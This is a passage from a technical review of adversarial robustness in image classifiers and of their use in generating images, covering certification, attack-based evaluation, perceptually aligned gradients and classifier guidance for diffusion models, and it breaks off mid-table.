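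The proof for two classes bounds the effect of a perturbation. Shifting the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the classifier that loses the most "hen" answers is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the probability of "hen" falls only to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

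One has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to a given radius. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

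These radii are small. An $L_2$ norm of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image equally, a radius of 0.5 covers only about a third of a brightness step per value. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than a proof of robustness to the commonly used $L_\infty$ budgets would be.

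### What exact verification can prove

Another approach works on the network itself, without random noise. For a given image and budget, a verification program looks for the smallest lead that the correct class's logit $z_y$ can have over any other:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{i\ne y}\;\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

If this minimum is above zero, no allowed perturbation changes the label. A complete verifier will find the right answer given enough time, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with network size. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they only compute a lower bound on the minimum. They may therefore fail to certify a robust image, but they never certify a vulnerable one.

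Interval bound propagation is the simplest incomplete method. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes, layer by layer, the range each unit could take. Suppose two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but the method treats the two ranges as independent and computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. This overestimation builds up through the layers.

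*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true robust accuracy lies between the share of images that a verifier certifies and the share that survive attack. For one MNIST network, attacks showed that at most 48% of the images were robust, while a fairly precise verifier certified only 22%. When Maleki and colleagues ran a faster verifier first and used the slower one only on the images the first could not certify, they certified 36% in less than half the time. The network was the same in both cases, so certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier.

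Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that kept 42.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then used that network to teach a second one, whose training also penalised wide intervals. The second network had a certified accuracy of 35.8% and an accuracy under attack of 36.7%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it classified only 53.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73.6% for the first network.

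A specialised architecture had a higher certified accuracy, 40.4%, on the same test. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Melis and colleagues reached 28.2% with a budget of only 1/255. Exact verification can determine whether a small network's label is stable around a particular photograph, but it can't yet do this at useful budgets for the large classifiers that people use to judge generated images.

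### Detectors and hidden gradients

Some researchers left the classifier unchanged and added a detector to reject adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such methods. A detector can do very well against attacks aimed only at the classifier but fail once an attacker includes its score in the objective and searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. This is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Nguyen and colleagues had already used the same kind of search to fool three networks at once.

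Other defences appeared to work because they left the attacker without a useful gradient, a problem called gradient masking. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change any label, but it pushes the softmax probabilities so close to 0% and 100% that the computed gradient can round to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust even though the same adversarial examples still fool it.

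Two attack techniques from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) became standard. The first is for defences that process the image in a way that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. The attacker can run the real processing step forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) explains. The second is for defences that alter the image at random. The attacker computes the gradient under many random draws and follows the average.

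### AutoAttack and today's records

Tailoring an attack to every defence takes skill and time, and people who test their own defences have little reason to try hard. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth searches at random using only the classifier's scores. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one ImageNet classifier's accuracy was 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

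*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard launched the same year, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Developers might tune defences to AutoAttack's four attacks, so the organisers also invite results from adaptive attacks.

According to Bunzel, the top entries in July 2026 were:

| Dataset | $L_\infty$ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
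| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% |

Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal features of adversarially trained networks. The leaderboard had no models newer than 2024, and it omits some results. For example, a large network adversarially trained on web-scale data beat an earlier ImageNet record by about 11 points, so 62% is probably not the best anyone has achieved.

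Bartoldson and colleagues roughly compared their CIFAR-10 network with people. The network, which held the record before *MeanSparse*, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team labelled those 2,629 images. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The comparison favours people, both because of that assumption and because the attack targeted the network. Three researchers are also a very small sample.

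Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images to be invalid because the perturbation had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. So part of the shortfall on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes from labels that no longer fit the images, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remains between the network and people.

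### A defence that passed AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) seemed to offer robustness without adversarial training. Their classifier takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several internal layers, and combines them with CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any single layer. It did well under AutoAttack. Its gradients were also perceptually aligned, so following the gradient for "cat" from a blank image produced cat-like features. Because many robust classifiers have such gradients, this looked like independent evidence of robustness.

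Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the classifier's randomness and CrossMax were masking its gradients. They attacked a version that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, then tested the resulting images on the real classifier. They also averaged gradients over random draws, took more steps and changed the loss. All attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 test images per dataset.

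| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. An existing check would also have shown that the original attack was too weak to establish that the defence worked. In this check, the tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the attack. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

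In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

The gradients did align with human perception, but most of the apparent robustness was not real. Guidance in image generation uses the gradient directly, so recognisable gradients may be useful for making images, as later work on image synthesis with robust classifiers explored, but they aren't evidence that a classifier is hard to fool.

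### What a sound test requires

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) highlights three of its requirements, which are using adaptive attacks, using several different kinds of attack, and checking that each attack has run long enough to stop improving. Zhang and colleagues' experience suggests also checking that every attacked image is within the perturbation budget.

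Impossibly high accuracy is another sign that an attack has missed images that would fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues noted that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could really score that well.

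*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a detector that keeps the classifier fixed and trains a second network as a verifier. The training images make the classifier choose a wrong class, mislead the verifier, and produce internal activations like those of genuine images of the wrong class (the class's "signature"). The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's chosen class, with the threshold set to wrongly reject about 5% of unaltered images.

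They attacked the classifier and verifier together, using PGD and two procedures that they had not used in training. With a budget of 8/255, between 51% and 58% of the successful adversarial examples got past the verifier, depending on the dataset and attack. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, let through 97% to 100%. The verifier is a large improvement on these detectors, but it still accepts more than half of the successful adversarial examples when the attacker has full knowledge. The similar results across the three attacks are weaker evidence than they would be if the attacks were unrelated, because one is a variant of PGD and another ends with PGD.

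The signatures did not improve detection. Removing them lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 57% to 51%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on unaltered images. Removing the adaptive training raised the bypass rate to 99.8%, so the verifier's resistance comes almost entirely from adversarial training.

Under an $L_2$ attack with a budget of 3.0, about 95% of the adversarial examples succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only 38% succeeded on STL-10, another photograph dataset. Image size may explain part of the difference. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.7 on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, and about 5.2 on a 96-by-96 image, the standard size in STL-10. The budget of 3.0 is well above the first figure and below the second.

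### Images with no original

All these tests start from a real photograph and limit how much an attacker may change it. An image generator starts from noise and has no original to stay close to. Its images will usually be much further than 8/255 from every photograph in the test set, so the classifier's robust accuracy on those photographs doesn't show how it will behave on generated images.

Certifying the generated image itself wouldn't solve this, because a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong. If a classifier labels a meaningless pattern "baseball", randomised smoothing may well certify that it will give every slightly altered version the same label.

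Robust accuracy also depends only on the top label, whereas guidance and ranking use the score. If a perturbation raises a mediocre picture's "hen" probability from 60% to 99%, a robustness test would count the classifier as correct both times, but a verifier choosing among a hundred pictures of hens might now rank that one first. A classifier whose labels don't change under small perturbations may still not sort images the way people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* states.

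Adversarial training may still help outside the perturbation budget used in training, because following the trained classifier's gradients often adds features that people recognise to an image. Measuring how far this benefit extends requires tests on generated images.

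## 2013 to 2025: making images with a classifier alone

A classifier can produce images without a generator. In activation maximisation, an optimiser starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. Researchers first used this method to find out what a network had learned. It is also a severe test of a guidance signal, because no second model corrects the classifier's mistakes.

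### Gradient ascent with a penalty

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to an ImageNet classifier. They looked for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I)-\lambda\|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, followed the gradient with the network's weights fixed, and added the average training image at the end. The pictures were understandable but unrealistic, with several aspects of a class's appearance mixed together in one image.

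A linear classifier shows why the method needs a penalty. If the score is $w^\top I$, scaling up any image with a positive score raises the score without limit. With the penalty, the best image is $w/(2\lambda)$, a scaled copy of the weights. The penalty limits only the overall size of the pixel values. Shuffling the pixels leaves $\|I\|_2$ unchanged, so the penalty does not favour a picture of a hen over the same pixels in random order.

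Simonyan and colleagues raised the logit rather than the probability, because an optimiser can also raise a probability by lowering the other classes' logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 67%. Lowering the other two logits to −2 raises that to 96% without adding evidence for the first class. The researchers also tried optimising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

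Later researchers hand-designed priors, which are assumptions about what images usually look like. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) uses a common one, the total variation penalty. It grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so unlike $\|I\|_2$, it penalises static. DeepDream, which Google engineers released in 2015, and similar methods also shift the image slightly at random between steps, so a pattern that raises the score only at one exact position gains little.

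### Plug and Play Generative Networks

Hand-made priors encode smoothness but not what animals or buildings look like. The three researchers behind the 2014 fooling images, working with two others, replaced them with priors learned from data. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, started from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Since $p(y)$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$ is the sum of a gradient for realism and a gradient for the class. Adding noise turns gradient ascent into an approximate way of sampling different images:

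$$x_{t+1}-x_t=\epsilon_1\,\nabla_x\log p(x_t)+\epsilon_2\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x_t)+\epsilon_3\,z_t$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more like images in general, the $\epsilon_2$ term raises the classifier's confidence in class $y$, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds variety through fresh Gaussian noise $z_t$. The gradient-based search for fooling images corresponds to weights of (0, 1, 0), so nothing keeps the image realistic. An $L_2$ penalty like Simonyan and colleagues' is a crude realism term that treats all images as samples from one Gaussian.

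For a better realism term, Nguyen and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. If $R(x)$ is its output and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise used in training, then for small $\sigma$

$$\nabla_x\log p(x)\approx\frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The direction from an image to its denoised version therefore points towards more likely images. A diffusion model provides the same kind of gradient at many noise levels, and classifier guidance adds a classifier's gradient for the target class. This makes the update rule a direct forerunner of classifier guidance.

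In pixel space, the autoencoder modeled real images poorly, and successive samples changed slowly. The researchers had more success searching over a code $h$, a list of features that a separate generator network turns into an image. The class gradient passes back through the generator to the code. An earlier version of this method, with only a simple Gaussian prior on the code, produced realistic images with little variety. Its pictures of cardoons were nearly all close-ups of a single plant on a green background, much like the nine training photographs that most strongly activated the "cardoon" output. With a learned prior, the images became more varied, and many were nearly photorealistic.

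The classifier was AlexNet, which had misclassified the 2014 fooling images. With a generator to restrict the search, its gradients were good enough to make recognisable pictures across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But when Nguyen and colleagues replaced AlexNet with a captioning network, some of the results were again unrecognisable images with high-scoring captions, despite the generator.

### Gradients that people can interpret

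Adversarial training offered a way to improve the class gradient itself. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the gradient of the loss as an image, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping the values. The gradient looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones.

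They then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in adversarial training, but allowed it to change the image far more than it could during training. An ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original photograph, while those of the adversarially trained networks often looked like images of another class. This property is now called perceptually aligned gradients.

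Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomised smoothing also produces perceptually aligned gradients, as adversarial training does. But most of the evidence is pictures that researchers judged by eye. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that establishing a real match with human perception would require experiments with human subjects.

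### One robust classifier for many tasks

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used these gradients to generate images. Because gradient descent always gives the same result from the same start, they needed a varied set of starting images, or seeds. For each class $y$ they computed the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the training images' pixel values and drew seeds from a Gaussian with those parameters. Such a seed has the typical colours and coarse layout of its class but no detailed object. They then ran PGD towards the class:

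$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. On ImageNet they took 60 steps with a budget of 40, although the classifier had been trained against perturbations of at most 3. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, a norm of 3 changes each value by about two brightness levels, and a norm of 40 by about 26. The gradients therefore remained useful well beyond the training budget.

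The classifier was a standard ResNet-50 with adversarial training and no special tuning. It classified only 45% of ImageNet images correctly, yet randomly chosen samples from many classes were recognisable. Changing what the optimiser may alter gave several other applications:

- To fill in a damaged region, they raised the score of the correct class while penalising changes elsewhere in the image.
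- To sharpen a small image, they enlarged it and allowed only a small change towards its class. The result was slightly closer to the original photograph than ordinary bicubic enlargement, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 against 21.30.
- To turn a sketch into a picture, they used the sketch as the starting image.
- To paint grass or sky into a chosen area, they raised one internal feature instead of a class score.

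They also turned horses into zebras and summer scenes into winter ones, using a separate classifier for each pair. In one case, following the gradient of a horse-and-zebra classifier trained with an $L_\infty$ budget did not turn a zebra into a plausible horse, seemingly because the classifier associated "horse" with blue sky. Adversarial training hadn't removed that bias, presumably because a blue sky is a large, stable feature that small perturbations can't erase.

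Santurkar and colleagues compared their samples with those of BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time:

| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Inception Score (higher is better) | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| ImageNet FID (lower is better) | 36.0 | 7.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 Inception Score (higher is better) | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |

The ImageNet images differed in size, which affects the comparison. BigGAN's were 256 by 256 pixels, and its Inception Score was only 166.5 at 128 by 128. But resolution doesn't explain why the Inception Score favours the classifier's images while FID favours BigGAN's. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their samples being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so images optimised for one classifier probably also get confident predictions from Inception, which raise the Inception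 Score. A GAN, by contrast, is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, which should improve its FID.

People could also recognise the objects in the robust classifier's images, so some of Inception's high-confidence predictions were justified, and the high Inception Score does not prove that the network was fooled. The score can't separate correct recognition from adversarial error. Barratt and Sharma had already obtained a score of about 900 from optimised images that looked no more natural than before. FID gives the more plausible ranking here because it compares the samples with real photographs, and the robust classifier's FID was much worse.

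### Why robust training changes the gradients

One explanation is based on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. An ordinary classifier's gradient points towards these features as well as towards visible ones. Adversarial training makes the non-robust features unreliable, so the network has to depend on larger features, which then dominate its gradient.

Tsipras and colleagues had worked out a simple example in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 others are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of just 0.03 in the label's direction. Averaging the weak features predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 reverses their means, and accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would still be 95% accurate under that attack.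 They proved that in this example any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A robust classifier must ignore the weak features and so loses some ordinary accuracy, which fits Santurkar and colleagues' 45%.

This explains what robust training removes, but not why an ordinary classifier's gradient should have any visible structure. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved that ordinary training leaves an important part of the gradient undetermined. Write $f_y$ for the logit of class $y$. The cross-entropy loss is

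$$\ell_y(x)=-f_y(x)+\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit lowers the first term of the loss by $g(x)$ and raises the second by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. The probabilities and the accuracy don't change either. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla_x g(x)$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. A logit's gradient can therefore be arbitrary without affecting how the network classifies.

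This exact result applies to the logits, which Simonyan and colleagues optimised. It does not change the gradient of the log-probability, which the Plug and Play update rule uses. For the log-probability, Srinivas and Fleuret gave a weaker argument based on adding a tiny, rapidly varying wave to the loss. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$, where $x_1$ is one pixel value, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope for that pixel by up to 10. Two networks with almost identical losses can therefore have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret also noted that when a classifier is very confident, the true gradient of the loss is close to zero, so small irregularities can easily dominate it.

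To explain where the structure comes from, they proposed treating each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, $p(x,y)\propto e^{f_y(x)}$. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of $f_y$ is then the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$, which reflects both how realistic the image is and how well it fits the class. On this view, by choosing the logit, Simonyan and colleagues used whatever the network had implicitly learned about realistic images, which the probability discards. But ordinary training doesn't force that implicit density to be accurate.

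Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100 by changing how well the implicit density matched the data. Score matching is a training method that improves the match, and they reversed it to make the match worse. They also tried a simple penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by gradient ascent from random inputs and measured how often a separately trained classifier gave them the intended class:

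| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images given the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the images was realistic, though score matching and the gradient penalty made them smoother. The results support the density explanation, but the gradient penalty did best even though it wasn't designed to model a density. Srinivas and Fleuret couldn't explain why. They conjectured that adversarial training works similarly, since it also limits how sharply the network's output changes around each image.

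More robustness doesn't always give better gradients. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared classifier gradients with independent estimates of the gradient of the data's log-density. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined, under all three robustness methods they tried. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues took advantage of this by training an ImageNet classifier with an $L_2$ budget of only 0.05, too small to make it robust by the usual standards. The classifier kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and still had structured gradients, while a strongly robust classifier tended to lose fine edges and details in the images.

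### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse relationship. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss added a second term to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\big(1-\cos(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c))\big)$$

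For each class $c$, the extra term rewarded a logit gradient that pointed along a target $g(x,c)$. In the simplest versions, the target pointed from the current image towards an example of class $c$, such as a single training image, the class average or the nearest image of that class. A more principled version took the targets from a diffusion model.

The resulting classifiers were much more robust than ordinary ones and comparable to adversarially trained ones, and they did better than the latter when data were scarce. Adding the new term to existing adversarial training methods improved robustness by up to 2.24% against the attacks used in training and up to 5.25% against others.

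These experiments show that training for aligned gradients can produce robustness, but not that every classifier with aligned gradients is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble had aligned gradients but failed under Zhang and colleagues' attacks. Ganz and colleagues' targets also differ from class to class, so a network can't match them all by adding the same function to every logit, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's proof. Their training therefore has to change how the network tells classes apart, whereas gradient pictures can look attractive without such a change.

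### Refining generated images and extending the method to text

A robust classifier can also improve an image that another generator has made. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, ran PGD on finished images to raise the probability of the intended class, with a budget to keep the result close to the original. When they didn't know the intended class, they used the classifier's own prediction. The same robust classifier improved images from both weak and strong generators, with only the budget adjusted. *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarialy-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination* (2024) says an ordinary classifier would not work here because its gradients act like meaningless noise. Even with a robust classifier, a wrong prediction would push the image toward the wrong class.

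CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, extends activation maximisation from fixed classes to text prompts. The optimiser raises the cosine similarity between CLIP's feature vectors for the image and the prompt. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues did this with an ordinary CLIP model, starting from noise (*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, 2024). At each step they randomly moved, distorted or recoloured the image or added noise, so that the similarity had to remain high despite these changes. For CLIPAG (2023), Ganz and Elad first fine-tuned CLIP with adversarial training. Their later, related method, EB-CLIP, also fine-tunes the model.

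### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable images from ordinary CLIP models without any further training. They left the model alone and changed how the optimiser represents the image. Instead of adjusting one full-size grid of pixels, it adjusts a set of grids with different resolutions, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224, and adds them together:

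$$x=x_0+\sum_r U_r P_r$$

$P_r$ is the grid at resolution $r$, $U_r$ enlarges it to full size, and $x_0$ is the starting image. The optimiser changes all the grids at once, with random shifts and added noise as in earlier methods.

Any image that these grids can form, the full-size grid could form by itself, so Direct Ascent Synthesis doesn't exclude a single adversarial pattern. It changes which images the optimiser reaches first. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full-size image, one step of plain gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes that image by

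$$\Delta x=\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^\top G$$

For the 1-by-1 grid, $U_r^\top$ sums the gradient over all 50,176 pixels of each colour. When the entries agree in sign, the sum is large and the whole image changes together, but entries with random signs mostly cancel. Coarse changes therefore grow quickly, while pixel-level noise is not amplified in this way. Photographs also vary mostly at coarse scales, and Fort and Whitaker report that their generated images have a similar spectrum.

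*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) used Direct Ascent Synthesis to try to make images that other models would also recognise, because unrestricted pixel optimisation exploits the quirks of one model and transfers poorly.

Fort and Whitaker showed the quality of their images with examples rather than FID scores. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) published a numerical comparison between Fort and Whitaker's method and their own in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, using 10,000 captions from the MS-COCO dataset. Their method represents the image as a small network that maps pixel coordinates to colours, much like the CPPNs behind the fooling images, but trains it from coarse detail to fine. It also uses real photographs to choose a starting point and keep the result natural.

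| Method | CLIP model | FID | CLIP similarity (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | Unchanged | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one model | Unchanged | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three models | Unchanged | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues | Unchanged | 72.5 | 38.6 |
| CLIPAG | Adversarially fine-tuned | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| EB-CLIP, standard size | Fine-tuned | 68.3 | 34.5 |
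| EB-CLIP, largest | Fine-tuned | 23.4 | 33.5 |

Kazemi and colleagues' images had by far the highest CLIP similarity but a very poor FID. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the target. Their own method showed the same trade-off. When they removed the photographs, the alignment step that depends on them, and the prepared starting point, CLIP similarity rose from 38.6 to 46.9 but FID worsened from 72.5 to 92.7.

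### Is robust training necessary?

A classifier does not need robust training to yield a recognisable image. Simonyan and colleagues produced such images with a simple penalty in 2013, Nguyen and colleagues produced much better ones with a learned generator, and Direct Ascent Synthesis needs neither a generator nor a robust model. In each case, the information about what images look like came from outside the classifier. Adversarial training builds some of that information into the classifier's gradient, which is why Santurkar and colleagues could optimise raw pixels.

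Robust training may still give better results. CLIPAG had a much better FID than every method that left CLIP unchanged, although the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and CLIPAG needed extra training. Optimising at several scales steers the search away from adversarial patterns, but the scoring model would still give those patterns high scores if another optimiser found them. A developer who relies on such a search has to keep it restricted, whereas a robust model resists at least the small perturbations it was trained against, whichever optimiser produces them.

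## 2021 to 2022: classifier guidance and the charge that it attacks the classifier

In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient pushes an image towards a class at each denoising step, while a diffusion model limits where that gradient can take the image by pulling it towards realistic pictures. Nguyen and colleagues' Plug and Play networks had added together the same two gradients in 2016, but with a much weaker model of realistic images. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol used classifier guidance to beat the best GANs on ImageNet. Later that year Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans asked whether guided images did well partly because they fooled the classifiers used to measure image quality.

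### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

A diffusion model trained without labels models $p(x_t)$, the distribution of noisy images at noise level $t$. To generate a hen, the sampler needs $p(x_t\mid y)$, the distribution of noisy hen pictures. As in the Plug and Play networks, Bayes' rule splits the gradient of its logarithm into a realism term and a class term:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

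The generator already supplies the first gradient on the right, because its noise prediction estimates that gradient up to a known factor:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

A classifier supplies the second gradient, which the sampler multiplies by a guidance scale $s$. The adjusted noise prediction is then

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

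This version works for samplers that add no fresh noise. For the others, Dhariwal and Nichol start from the Gaussian that the generator uses to draw the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Conditioning on the class multiplies this Gaussian by $p(y\mid x)$. If the steps are small, $\log p(y\mid x)$ is nearly a straight line around $\mu$, with some slope $g$, and the logarithm of the product is

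$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+(x-\mu)^\top g+\text{constant}$$

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean of $\mu+\Sigma g$, or $\mu+s\Sigma g$ with guidance scale $s$. If one pixel value has a variance of 0.0004 and a slope of 50, its mean shifts by 0.02 at $s=1$ and by 0.2 at $s=10$.

### Why the classifier must train on noisy images

The formula uses $p(y\mid x_t)$, the probability of the class given the noisy image, which can be very different from the probability given a clean one. Suppose the real content of an image is a single number $x_1$, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for hens and −1 for ducks. For a clean image, the log-odds of "hen" are $2x_1$. At a noise level where $\alpha_t=0.01$, the means shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, and the correct log-odds are only $0.2x_1$. A classifier trained only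 on clean images would still compute $2x_1$, so its guidance would be ten times too strong.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had already described how to train a time-dependent classifier on labelled images with random amounts of noise added, and had used one to steer a CIFAR-10 generator trained without labels. Dhariwal and Nichol did the same on ImageNet. They built the classifier from the first half of their diffusion network and randomly cropped the training images to reduce overfitting.

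Guidance can work with a model that was not trained on noisy images, but less well. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained a version of CLIP on noisy images to guide a text-to-image generator. Guidance from this version compared favourably with guidance from the public CLIP model, which needed extra tricks such as data augmentation. They suspected that the public model worked less well because the partly denoised images were too unlike its training data.

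### Guidance on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on a generator trained without labels and on a class-conditional one, which also takes the class as an input. For images of 256 by 256 pixels they report:

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | None | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
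| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional | None | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
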